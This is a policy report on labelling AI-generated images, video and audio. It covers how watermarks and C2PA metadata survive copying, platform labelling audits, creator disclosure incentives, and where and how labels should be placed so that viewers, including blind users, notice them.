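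Restricting access to the detector harms recipients less for text than it would for pictures, because a detector could rarely give a reliable result on a short message. But a company should not be able to use this to justify restricting access forever. It should publish the detector's error rates for different lengths of text and, if the results are good enough, open it for long passages.

### How much do two layers help?

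For most content, the EU code asks providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) informed the code's drafting and covered text, audio, and images and video. In the study of images and video, Fritz concluded that no single technique was a complete solution in every context.

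In a review of existing research finished in October 2025, Fritz found no common benchmark and little evidence from large-scale use. The review gives good reasons to use more than one layer, but it can't show that two are enough.

Suppose 1,000 AI pictures go through the usual mixture of uploads and screenshots, and signed metadata survives on 100 of them while the watermark remains readable in 800. If the two losses are independent, 820 pictures keep at least one signal. Adding the watermark to the metadata therefore preserves a signal on 720 more pictures, while adding the metadata to the watermark does so on only 20 more. In practice, the metadata would probably add fewer than 20, because handling that damages one signal tends to damage the other.

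Metadata is therefore a weak backup for a watermark. It is still useful on the 100 pictures where it survives, because its detail lets a platform write "Background replaced with AI" instead of a vague "AI info".

A platform can also check the two layers against each other. Suppose someone removes the record from an AI picture and signs the picture again as a camera photograph, but the AI watermark remains. The contradiction is a strong reason to investigate. The sequence Young and colleagues propose would miss it, because their software stops once it finds a valid signed record that matches the file. Stopping there saves time and is reasonable when the signer is a well-secured company. For records signed on ordinary computers, or for pictures likely to cause serious harm, a platform should read the watermark as well.

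Young and colleagues favour linking signed metadata and watermarks, and recommend considering fingerprints as a third layer where the risk of abuse is high. None of these layers helps if the forger uses a generator that adds no marks.

Even both layers together are of little use to recipients without a working detector. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. They found no dedicated detector at seven of them. Across 243 tests of the other six companies' detectors, only one detector identified every image made with its own company's tool. The other five each missed at least one, but this result doesn't show how often they erred. The tests took place only ten days after new EU and Californian rules took effect, and some tools may have improved since.

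Recipients still have to choose the right company's checker. EBU Spotlight lists separate checkers from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, and reports that OpenAI's does not yet accept video. The code calls for a common way to detect watermarks by February 2027. Until then, a news organisation or charity could help by offering one page that sends a file to every public checker, provided it warns users that using several checkers produces more false alarms than using one.

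Before release, a company can test the whole system by handling pictures the way users will. It could generate 1,000 images, then save each one, crop it, send it through a messaging app, take a screenshot and photograph the screen, running its public detector after every step. If the company published the share detected at each step and the number of false alarms on at least 30,000 human-made pictures, platforms would know which results are safe to turn into labels.

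## Getting platforms to read the marks and show a label

Even a mark that survives copying helps recipients only if a platform reads it and shows them a label. Companies and journalists often use "adoption" of C2PA to mean four different things: organisations that have signed up, tools and cameras that write signed records, platforms that keep those records, and posts on which a viewer sees a label. Only the last can warn someone scrolling past a fake.

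### Four measures of adoption

The number people quote most often is 6,000. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that promotes Content Credentials, gives this as its own membership in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. The Next Web reported it as C2PA's membership. A summary on C2PA's website in February 2026 said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of the standard, but in the full announcement, C2PA claimed only that thousands of organisations implement Content Credentials and contribute to their development. The membership figure shows little more than interest, because a newspaper can join without ever signing a picture.

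The best source for tools and cameras is C2PA's public list of products that have passed its conformity tests. But C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that the list also includes software that reads records and companies that issue certificates, so its length can't be used to count the tools that write records. Recent cameras that write records include Google's Pixel 10 phone and Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera. Six of the ten popular AI tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September 2026 produced files with a C2PA record that a public checker could verify.

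A platform has to check the source type in such a record before labeling a file, because ordinary photos can have a record too. According to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, the Pixel 10 adds a source type to every photo it takes. Ordinary photos get "computational capture", and photos changed with the phone's AI tools get "Edited using Generative AI".

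Far fewer platforms keep the records. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, most of the original marks were gone. Ordinary websites lose records too. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* notes that Cloudflare, which delivers images for many of these sites, preserves Content Credentials only if the site's owner has turned that setting on.

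Figures for the labels that viewers see are either very large or rather poor, depending on who counts. C2PA (2026) reported in July that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total includes labels added by creators, and without the number of AI posts on TikTok, it can't be used to calculate coverage, the share of content needing a label that has one. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts a "view" whenever an "AI info" label appears on a user's screen, so it also leaves out posts that should have a label but don't. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main figures behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Outsiders who want to know the coverage therefore have to measure it themselves.

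### Uploading 17 AI files to four platforms

In the most detailed recent measurement, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten widely used AI tools on 21 September 2026 for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. They examined each file with a metadata viewer, a C2PA checker and the detectors from Google and OpenAI, and found a machine-readable mark in 15 of them. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

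They then posted the files publicly from an empty account, waited 24 hours and looked for labels. YouTube took only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in total. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

Of the 23 uploads that got no label, 18 had a machine-readable mark, so missing marks explain only a few of the failures. The platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads that had a verifiable C2PA record, but only 6 of the 14 that had an AI tag elsewhere in the metadata. Gemini was the only tool whose output got a label on every platform. X labelled nothing from Adobe or from TikTok's sister app CapCut. TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI, though it had joined C2PA's steering committee two months earlier.

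Instagram and YouTube each labeled one of Luma's files. Neither file had a machine-readable mark, so the platforms probably identified them with their own AI detectors.

The download test matters because people copy posts from one platform to another. If someone saves an AI-generated Reel from Instagram and posts it on TikTok, the copy will usually lack Instagram's label and the original C2PA record. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the signals Google's and OpenAI's detectors look for mostly survived the download, so a platform that read them could still label the copy.

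TikTok has a partial solution, which is to write its own AI label into the files people download, as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record. It was the only one of the four platforms to do so consistently, though YouTube did so for some files. If every platform did this consistently, a label could follow a video from one platform to the next.

This was a small test with one prompt, one account and one day of uploads. The researchers left the marks intact, so the test shows how well platforms handle AI content from people who are not trying to hide anything.

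### Deepfakes on risky topics

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts at the end of August 2026 to see what platforms label in practice. They used new accounts and searched for 20 keywords. Fifteen were about subjects where fakes could harm the public, such as "war", "police", "storm" and "politician", and five were about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

In a random sample of 500 posts, the annotators judged 75 to be deepfakes under the four EU criteria. Of these, 43 came from the 400 posts on risky topics. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had been labelled through the platform's labelling system, by either the creator or the platform.

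The figure is uncertain because the study found only 43 deepfakes. The Wilson interval runs from about 20% to 47%, which accounts only for chance, not for the choice of keywords or annotators' mistakes. The results for single platforms are weaker still, because the deepfakes were spread over four of them, so the study cannot rank the platforms reliably. It does support the conclusion that most of the deepfakes it found on these subjects had no platform label.

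The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few must have had far more views than the rest. These figures cover only the 59 posts that displayed a view count, and they combine labelled and unlabelled deepfakes from both sets of keywords, so they don't measure the audience for the 29 unlabelled deepfakes on risky topics. The researchers also collected posts that the platforms were actively recommending, which probably favours popular ones, but people were clearly seeing these deepfakes.

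The annotators were deliberately conservative, counting a post as generated or manipulated only if it had clear visual signs, so the best fakes could pass as real. It is hard to guess whether this makes the 33% coverage figure too high or too low. If the best fakes also tend to have no marks, the true coverage is lower. But the platforms had labelled five posts in which the annotators found no clear signs of AI, perhaps because the files had invisible marks. Such cases would raise the coverage. They are also a good argument for machine-readable marks, since the annotators could not tell that these posts were AI even after looking at them for a long time.

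Some of the posts without a platform label had another kind of disclosure. Of 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts, 31 had a visible notice or watermark in the picture, though for 14 this was only Gemini's small sparkle. Most of the 31 also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. Among the deepfakes on risky topics, only one caption used an AI keyword.

Platforms can also delete a fake or limit who sees it. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, four of the deepfakes were gone, including two that had been labelled. Four others, all sexual and all on X, were age-restricted. Deletion therefore did little to make up for the missing labels, although the sample could not include fakes that platforms had removed before August.

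Posts found through the AI keywords had labels much more often. People who write "madewithai" in a caption are probably more willing to declare AI use and less likely to strip the marks. An auditor who searches only for AI hashtags will tend to overestimate the share of AI posts that have labels, because deceptive posts are the least likely to use those hashtags.

### Setting the results against Indicator's audits

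In the first of its two upload tests, published in October 2025, Indicator put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

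Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows those results alongside the results of the September upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
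| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The mix of AI tools tested can change a platform's score completely, so the table does not necessarily show six months' progress. IPTC reports that in March LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which gave it two tools out of three, or 67%. Without Meta's files, it would have scored 100%. Pinterest also scored 67%, but it recognised OpenAI and Meta and not Google, so it would have scored zero on a test with only Google's files.

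Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten tools, most of which Indicator had not tried, with at most one image and one video per tool. Indicator varied the device it used for uploading, which also affected the result. The two teams may have counted labels differently, since Instagram shows some of its labels only in a post's description. The EU's marking rules also began to apply between the two tests, although systems already on the market had four more months to comply.

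Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is large enough that some of it is probably real. In March, according to IPTC, Instagram seemed to read one kind of metadata but not C2PA records. In September, it labelled all 11 test files that had a verifiable C2PA record. The simplest explanation is that Meta had started reading these records by then.

The 33% from October 2025 and the 33% for deepfakes on risky topics match only by coincidence. Indicator knew that every file was AI-made because it had made them itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied posts by strangers, some of whom had probably removed the marks or used tools that add none. Their search for deepfakes comes closer to measuring what recipients experience, while Indicator's upload test measures whether the platforms' labeling systems work.

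None of these tests can show how often platforms put AI labels on human-made content, because every uploaded file came from an AI tool. A platform that labelled everything would have scored 100%. There is some evidence that platforms overuse labels. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube videos and found that YouTube often labelled videos that did not need a label under its own rules. An auditor should therefore also upload genuine photographs and videos, some with ordinary edits, and report both missing labels on AI files and AI labels on genuine files.

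The audits also need repeating, because a platform that passes one could later fail without anyone outside the company knowing. In March, YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content that Indicator uploaded, but in September it missed the only OpenAI video in the test. The researchers had made that video through OpenAI's page for software developers, which may have produced a slightly different file, or YouTube's software may have changed.

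### Why labels go missing

Much of the trouble in March came from incompatible metadata. All three AI companies used the same standard term for media made by a trained AI model, taken from IPTC's Digital Source Type vocabulary. Meta wrote the term into the file's ordinary metadata, while Google and OpenAI put it inside a C2PA record. LinkedIn checked only the C2PA record and Instagram only the ordinary metadata, so each missed files that were clearly marked as AI-made.

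Pinterest looked in both places but could read only OpenAI's records, because Google used a different version of the C2PA standard with a more complicated structure. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the term in both places. This takes almost no effort and lets platforms that read only one place still find the term. Platforms should read both places and test their software against the current output of every major tool.

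C2PA's move to a new official list of trusted signers could add to the confusion. C2PA froze the old interim list on 1 January 2026, but it still regards files signed with a valid certificate from that list as valid under the older rules. Platforms have to support both lists, because one that checked only the new list could ignore records in millions of older files.

How a file reaches the platform also matters. Indicator found that its results depended partly on the device it uploaded from, probably because some apps and phones convert or compress a picture before sending it, which removes the metadata before the platform can check it. A user who makes a picture on a laptop, sends it to her phone through a chat app and posts it from there may remove the metadata without meaning to. Platforms can reduce these losses by having their apps read the marks before compressing the file.

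Instagram has started to do something similar. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that Instagram and its video editor Edits now show creators a notice before they post a file that contains signs of AI use. A creator who forgot to declare the AI use can then do so.

Other files never had a mark that the platform could read. Luma's two files had no mark. Those from Kling AI and HappyHorse had an "AIGC" (AI-generated content) metadata tag instead of a working C2PA record, and X labelled none of them. Even Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai when Indicator tested them. In all these cases, as with open-source models and stripped files, the platform depends on its own detector or on the person who posts the content.

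### What creators lose by disclosing

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had added 42% of Instagram's labels and 37% of TikTok's. In data from early 2025, Kuipers found hardly any TikTok labels that the platform itself seemed to have applied, so automatic labelling has grown since then. But when a file has no marks, the main protection is still disclosure by creators, who have reasons to avoid it.

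Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied those reasons in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. They analysed engagement on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy, and ran eight preregistered experiments, whose plans they published before collecting the data. The TikTok analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says, a newsletter that summarises marketing research. Labels reduced engagement, and Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* puts the loss at 7% to 8% of likes.

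Carney and colleagues attribute the effect to a weaker "parasocial" connection, the one-sided bond that followers feel with a creator they have never met. They ruled out concerns about quality and wariness of artificial content as explanations. The label weakened the bond partly because people thought the creator had put in less effort, and disclosures that indicated more effort reduced the loss.

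Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School, similarly reports that people in the school's research responded less to posts labelled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced, especially when the content appealed to their emotions.

Kuipers found what seems to be the opposite result, that labelled TikTok videos had a higher median number of views than unlabelled ones. Both results can be true, because views depend heavily on what TikTok recommends, whereas people like a video after seeing it and perhaps its label. Kuipers also compared different videos, so popular creators may have used the label more. All of those videos had AI-related hashtags, so many viewers would have expected AI anyway. The experiments by Carney and colleagues are better evidence of the label's own effect.

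Platforms could use the finding about effort to make disclosure less damaging to creators. A history teacher, for example, might write "Researched and narrated by me; street scenes made with AI". This is more accurate than a bare "AI-generated" and gives her credit for her work. The platform should still show its standard label next to her text, because a forger could also claim to have done careful research.

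Better wording will not persuade someone who posts a fake bombing to cause panic, because disclosing the fake would defeat the purpose of the post. The creator of a history video risks only a few likes by disclosing. Forgers have to be caught, so the effectiveness of penalties depends on how well fakes can be detected.

### Meta's penalties for undisclosed AI

On 2 December 2026, Meta gave creators a stronger reason to disclose. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI posts if it detects AI use that the creator has not declared. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook is doing the same. Both platforms notify the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly fail to disclose face restrictions on everything they post.

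Meta now requires creators to label realistic images as well as video and audio. Its earlier help page did not require labels on images. Minor edits and obvious cartoons remain exempt.

A simplified calculation shows when the penalty should work. Let c be the share of likes that a creator loses by disclosing, r the share that comes from recommendations, and d the chance that the platform detects undisclosed AI. If detection removes the post from recommendations immediately, staying silent costs more than disclosing when:

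d × r > c

If we take c as 7.5%, from the TikTok research, and assume r is 60%, disclosing is the better choice when the chance of detection is above 12.5%. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 test files in September, so a creator who leaves the marks in place would be better off disclosing.

In practice, the penalty is milder because a creator can wait to be caught, then add the label and become eligible for recommendations again, losing only the reach in between. If the platform takes two days to detect a video that gets most of its likes on the first day, the creator loses very little. Fast detection and the restrictions on repeat offenders therefore matter more than the penalty for a single post. The rule is only days old, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce it effectively.

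The penalty also leaves some recipients unprotected, because a post that has dropped out of recommendations can still reach the account's followers and anyone who gets a link to it. If Meta has strong evidence that the post is AI-generated, such as a valid mark, it should show the label without waiting for the creator.

The rule could also hurt honest photographers by giving them a reason to label real photographs as AI-made. Suppose the detector flags a real photograph of a flood. The photographer can ask for a review, which may take longer than the picture stays newsworthy, or she can get her reach back by declaring that AI made it. Meta could avoid this by restoring the reach of disputed posts while a person reviews them, at least for accounts with a good record.

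### YouTube's automatic labels

YouTube chose to add labels without a penalty. It has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024, and in May 2026 it began labeling some undisclosed content itself. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that the platform adds the label automatically if a creator has not said whether a video uses AI and its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use.

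If YouTube's detection system added that label and the creator thinks it is wrong, they can change the disclosure in YouTube Studio, the site's page for managing videos. The label is permanent if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools, such as Veo or Dream Screen, or has C2PA metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated.

This division is sensible because YouTube knows what its own tools have made, and a C2PA record marking a video as fully AI-generated is rarely wrong. An AI detector makes more mistakes, so letting creators correct its labels protects people who film real events. But a forger can strip the metadata from a fake riot video, leaving YouTube with only its detector to rely on, and then use the same setting to remove any label the detector adds.

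SynthID could close some of that gap. The Next Web reported that YouTube's system can read the watermark, but YouTube does not name it among the reasons for a permanent label. YouTube could make the label permanent when the match is strong, and let people appeal if they used a Google tool only to retouch real footage.

If a label rests on the detector alone, YouTube could let creators of gaming or cookery videos remove it freely, but check the video first if it appears to show a war, an election or a disaster. Until someone has checked, the label could read "May contain AI-generated scenes; the uploader disputes this". That wording would be fair to an honest uploader and still give viewers a reason for caution.

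X is testing a different remedy for mistaken labels, in which each automatic label explains why X flagged the post. Its head of brand safety showed examples in November. In *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that the explanations should make it easier for creators to challenge errors, and that X hopes to use their feedback to improve its detection. This would be a considerable change for X, which in August did not require creators to disclose AI use and named no detection methods. X will need to check the challenges before it trains on them, or forgers could use false challenges to make the system miss their work.

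YouTube says that a label alone does not affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, and Instagram says that labelling does not reduce a post's reach. These promises cover only what the platforms do directly, but a label could still reduce a video's reach indirectly if viewers like labelled videos less and the recommendation system favours videos that people like. A platform could test this by hiding the label on low-risk videos from a small random group of viewers and comparing how widely its system recommends the videos with and without the label. If the label did reduce reach, the platform could correct for the lost likes in its rankings, which would give honest creators less reason to avoid disclosing their use of AI.

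## Placing the label where people will notice it

Some AI labels appear only after a click, so most viewers may never see them. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, all the AI labels on TikTok and X were visible straight away, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. Across the four platforms, about 430 of nearly 2,000 labels (22%) appeared only in the post's description.

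Some AI labels on Instagram and YouTube are in the video's description, so finding them takes one or two clicks. Viewers who believe the video have no reason to look there. Instagram's label reads "Likely made with AI", and viewers can tap it for an explanation. YouTube's reads "Made with AI".

YouTube places its AI labels more prominently on videos that are more likely to deceive. In May 2026, it announced that it would move the label for realistic AI content to just below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts. Disclosures for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos stay in the expanded description, which is reasonable because few people mistake a cartoon for a recording.

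Instagram's hidden labels are harder to defend. Instagram adds all of them itself, so viewers may miss the label when the creator has not disclosed using AI. The audit does not show how many of these posts were realistic fakes.

### On the content or beside it

In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 blind or low-vision people, who shared their screens while exploring selected images, videos and recordings on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels. They paid more attention to titles, descriptions and comments, which were easier to see and already familiar. The study is too small to estimate reliably how often people notice the labels, and YouTube has since moved its label. Still, the finding suggests that people look for information where they usually find it.

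The AdChoices icon, a small blue triangle in the corner of many online adverts, means an advertiser may have used someone's browsing history to choose the advert. In *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?* (2012), Leon and colleagues tested such notices on 1,505 people. Half remembered the adverts they had seen, but only 12% correctly remembered the short text attached to the icon. Most also thought clicking the notice would open more adverts.

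People may overlook AdChoices partly because they ignore adverts in general. Sponsored articles are a closer comparison, since readers choose to read them and may take them for journalism. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article with various disclosures, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. In a smaller eye-tracking experiment, about 90% of participants looked at the disclosure when it was in the middle of the article, compared with 60% when it was below the article and 40% when it was above.

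Labels at the top of the page did poorly, which is awkward for regulators, who tend to want disclosures there. Readers probably skip the strip above an article because it usually holds menus and banners. In a video feed, the picture corresponds to the middle of the article, so a label on the picture should do better than one beside the username.

Of 100 deepfakes on risky topics, the platforms in the audit would label about 33. If 78% of those labels were visible without a click, viewers could see about 26, and if they noticed only 40% of those, a typical viewer would notice about ten. The 40% comes from sponsored articles, and realistic fakes may get visible labels more often than other posts, so the true figure could be quite different. But a platform that measures only how many posts it labels will overstate how many warnings people notice.

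### What eye-tracking shows about AI labels

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze and brain activity of 30 people in a laboratory as they viewed real and AI-generated faces labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all. The labels did not change how soon people first looked at a face, but they led people to make about 4% more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) while exploring it, each about 5% shorter.

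An early brain response, 200 to 350 milliseconds after the face appeared, was larger when a label was present. A later response, which researchers associate with reassessing something already seen, was larger when the label was wrong. So people can take in a short label very quickly when they see one face at a time. The experiment did not measure how many people would notice a label while scrolling.

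The result for wrong labels may not apply to the best fakes either. The researchers chose AI faces that earlier raters had consistently recognised as artificial, so participants had some chance of seeing that "Made by a human" was false. When a fake looks real, viewers may see nothing that contradicts the label.

A label's length also seems to matter. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a school in Henan, China. Some saw news posts with the line "Image is AI-generated" at the bottom, while others saw a longer line in the same place, with an explanation that the AI had learned from many images and a request to be careful. On average, students looked at the short label for longer.

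The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the researchers appear to have measured viewing time per pixel, so a label twice as large needs twice the viewing time to score the same. The longer label also combined a technical explanation with a warning, and either could have put students off. Still, students in the short-label group spent more time on the posts as a whole, averaging 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.5 without a label and 2.3 with the long one. This somewhat supports putting a few words on the picture and the rest behind a tap.

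### How early, how long and how often

With an opening card, viewers learn about AI use before they see anything else, but the card delays the video, and anyone who joins later misses it. A label on the video itself doesn't delay it and can stay on screen. If the platform shows a still preview first, the label should be on that too, because many people see only the preview.

The best evidence on duration again comes from advertising. In *Sponsorship Disclosure* (2012), Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens showed 116 people a television programme containing sponsored content, with either no disclosure or one lasting three or six seconds. The six-second disclosure was more effective than the three-second one at making viewers recognise the content as advertising. Six seconds is nearly a third of a 20-second video, and many viewers will have scrolled on by then, so designers may as well keep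 the label on screen throughout short videos.

A label that is always there is subject to habituation, the tendency to respond less to something after seeing it repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

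AI labels are already common enough for this to matter. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, an average of 9% of posts on risky topics had a label, so someone who scrolled through 200 such posts would pass about 18 labels. AI labels are also easy to ignore from the start because, unlike security warnings, they don't interrupt people.

Platforms should not change the label's whole appearance every time, because that would make it harder to recognise. They could keep the letters "AI" in the same place and vary the words beside them to say what the AI did. A label such as "AI: face replaced" gives something new to read to a regular user who has already seen "AI info" many times.

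### When to interrupt the viewer

A label can also block the content until the viewer responds. For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent 60 people simulated phishing emails that led to fake websites. When the browser blocked the page with a warning, 79% of people heeded it. Only one participant heeded a warning that left the page usable.

Kaiser and colleagues found a similar difference with disinformation in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2021). People routinely ignored warnings placed alongside search results or pages, but they noticed warnings that covered the page and looked for information elsewhere. This study is closer to the problem of AI fakes because the danger was a false story rather than a stolen password.

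People can start to ignore interruptions if they learn that most don't matter. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. Those faults were often harmless, so people learned that they could safely continue. They clicked through only about a third of Firefox's certificate warnings, so design matters too.

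If a platform put a warning screen over every AI-generated video, users would soon learn to tap through. It should interrupt viewing only for content that a fact-checker has found false and that could do serious harm, such as a fabricated evacuation order, and the warning should say what is false. An AI detector's guess is not enough reason to cover a video, because the footage may be genuine. If a post is only probably fake, the platform could ask people to confirm before they share it. This leaves viewing uninterrupted and reaches people just before they might spread a fake.

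### The EU code's placement rules

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues as a two-tier framework, with general rules for every format and more specific ones for each. Under the general rules, people must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking or paying sustained attention. It must appear by the time they first encounter the content, stay long enough for them to notice it and stand out against any background. It should also be part of the content or look that way, for example as an overlay in the app.

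| Format | What the code requires | How this fits the noticing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A label where no other element covers it, for example in the top right corner | Putting it on the picture is sensible, but people may overlook a corner and can easily crop it |
| Video | A label at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every interruption | Short videos need a label throughout, which the code only encourages |
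| Audio | A spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders where appropriate and at least after interruptions, plus a visual label if there is a screen | Reminders reach late joiners, but a short clip can miss them |
| Text | A label above the text, near the headline or in the publication details at the beginning | Readers may skip it, so long articles should repeat it further down |

The code's general rules fit the evidence better than some of its examples do. A label that people have to click to see would not satisfy those rules, but the code sets no minimum size or duration. Smashing Magazine concludes that a label that flashes for a second does not comply, which seems right, but people could still disagree about whether two or three seconds is enough. A designer can settle this by showing the video to people in a realistic feed and asking them afterwards whether they saw a label.

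The rules are looser for art, satire and fiction, so that a label does not spoil the work. A publisher may put the label next to the picture frame, on an exhibition ticket or in the credits. The code's examples include end credits, but these come too late to meet the same passage's requirement for disclosure by the time of first exposure. Satire often deceives people after someone has cut it out of the programme that made the joke clear, so satirists who use realistic footage should put a small label on the picture even if the code lets them put it elsewhere.

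By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code by Bontcheva and colleagues. Its placement rules apply only to deployers, and it merely encourages them to work with platforms to keep the label with the content. A broadcaster's video can therefore lose its label when someone else reposts it, even if the broadcaster followed every rule. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the code leaves questions open about AI content on social media.

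### People whom visual labels miss

Blind people often use a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a page or in an app. It reads text that the app supplies in its code and normally cannot read words that are part of a picture or video, so it may miss a label in the pixels. Recipients therefore need both a label in the app's text, which a screen reader can speak, and one in the pixels, which usually remains when someone reposts the file and the text label is lost.

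In interviews by Ide and colleagues, sighted people looked for distorted faces and odd movements and listened for unnatural voices. Blind and low-vision participants relied mainly on sound and their usual assistive tools, which left them fewer ways to identify AI content. Ide and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Sharevski and Zeidieh, in which misinformation warnings on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users because of poor accessibility and design.

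Besides being supplied as text, the label needs to come early in the order the screen reader speaks. If it comes after the username, the caption and a row of buttons, a blind user may have heard the whole video before reaching it. The platform should have the screen reader say "AI-generated video" first, and hold back the video's own sound for the second or so this takes. People who don't use a screen reader wouldn't hear the notice, so it wouldn't annoy them.

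The code requires accessible disclosure, and its examples include audio descriptions, high-contrast icons and labels that assistive technology can detect. For people who are deaf or hard of hearing, it suggests a vibration before a deepfake recording plays. A vibration alone doesn't tell them that the recording is a deepfake, so a phone should show a written label at the same time. For video deepfakes, the code lists a spoken notice as an optional addition to the visual label. Publishers should include one when the soundtrack could deceive someone who cannot see the picture, as with a cloned voice or a fake emergency broadcast.

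We can learn little about children or older people from the experiments on AI labels. The youngest students in Henan were 15, and only 2.9% of the people recruited to rate faces for Mitrevska and colleagues were 65 or older. Young children may not be able to read a label, so children's apps should use speech. Many older people need larger letters and stronger contrast, and may need more time to read. Designers should therefore test the label with older people on an ordinary phone held at arm's length.

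### A 20-second video on its way to a phone

Suppose a regional broadcaster uses AI to make a 20-second widescreen video of how a local dam might fail, and discloses the use of AI when posting it. Someone saves the video, keeps only seconds 8 to 16, when the wall gives way, and posts the clip on another platform as breaking news. A third person crops the clip to fill an upright phone screen, and a commuter watches it with the sound off.

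The table follows six ways of placing the disclosure, and assumes that nobody tries to erase it.

| Placement | Original post | Eight-second clip | Upright copy on the phone | Can a screen reader user hear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's label beside the video | Visible | Lost, unless the second platform adds its own | Lost, with the same exception | On the original post, if the app supplies it as text |
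| "AI reconstruction" in the caption | Visible | Lost | Lost | On the original post |
| Opening card for three seconds | Visible to people who see the start | Lost | Lost | No |
| Spoken notice at the start | Audible with the sound on | Lost | Lost | On the original post |
| Label in the top right corner throughout | Visible | Visible | Lost | No |
| Label near the top centre throughout | Visible | Visible | Visible | No |

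Cropping a widescreen video to an upright shape can remove a label in the corner. A widescreen frame is typically 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. An upright crop that keeps the full height is about 608 pixels wide, or 32% of the original width. Unless the person cropping the video moves the frame to one side, only the middle third remains. The top right corner, which the code gives as an example, is therefore a poor place for a label on widescreen video. That corner is safer on a video that is upright from the start, provided the app's buttons do not cover the label.

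Repeating the label at intervals would not help much either. Let d be the number of seconds the label stays up each time, P the number of seconds from the start of one appearance to the start of the next, and L the length of the clip. In the worst case, the clip begins just after the label has appeared, so viewers have to wait almost P seconds for the next one and then d seconds to see all of it. Every clip is certain to contain one complete appearance only if:

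P + d ≤ L

A three-second label would have to start every five seconds to appear in full in any eight-second clip. It would then be on screen 60% of the time, so the broadcaster might as well show it continuously. Intervals make more sense in a long programme. If the broadcaster expects clips of 30 seconds, a six-second label every 24 seconds is enough.

The label also has to be large enough to read on a phone. A typical phone held upright shows the widescreen original about 65 millimetres wide, so letters 40 pixels high would be only 1.4 millimetres tall. Letters 80 pixels high would be 2.7 millimetres tall and much easier to read. They would look rather big on a television, but the broadcaster could make a separate version for that.

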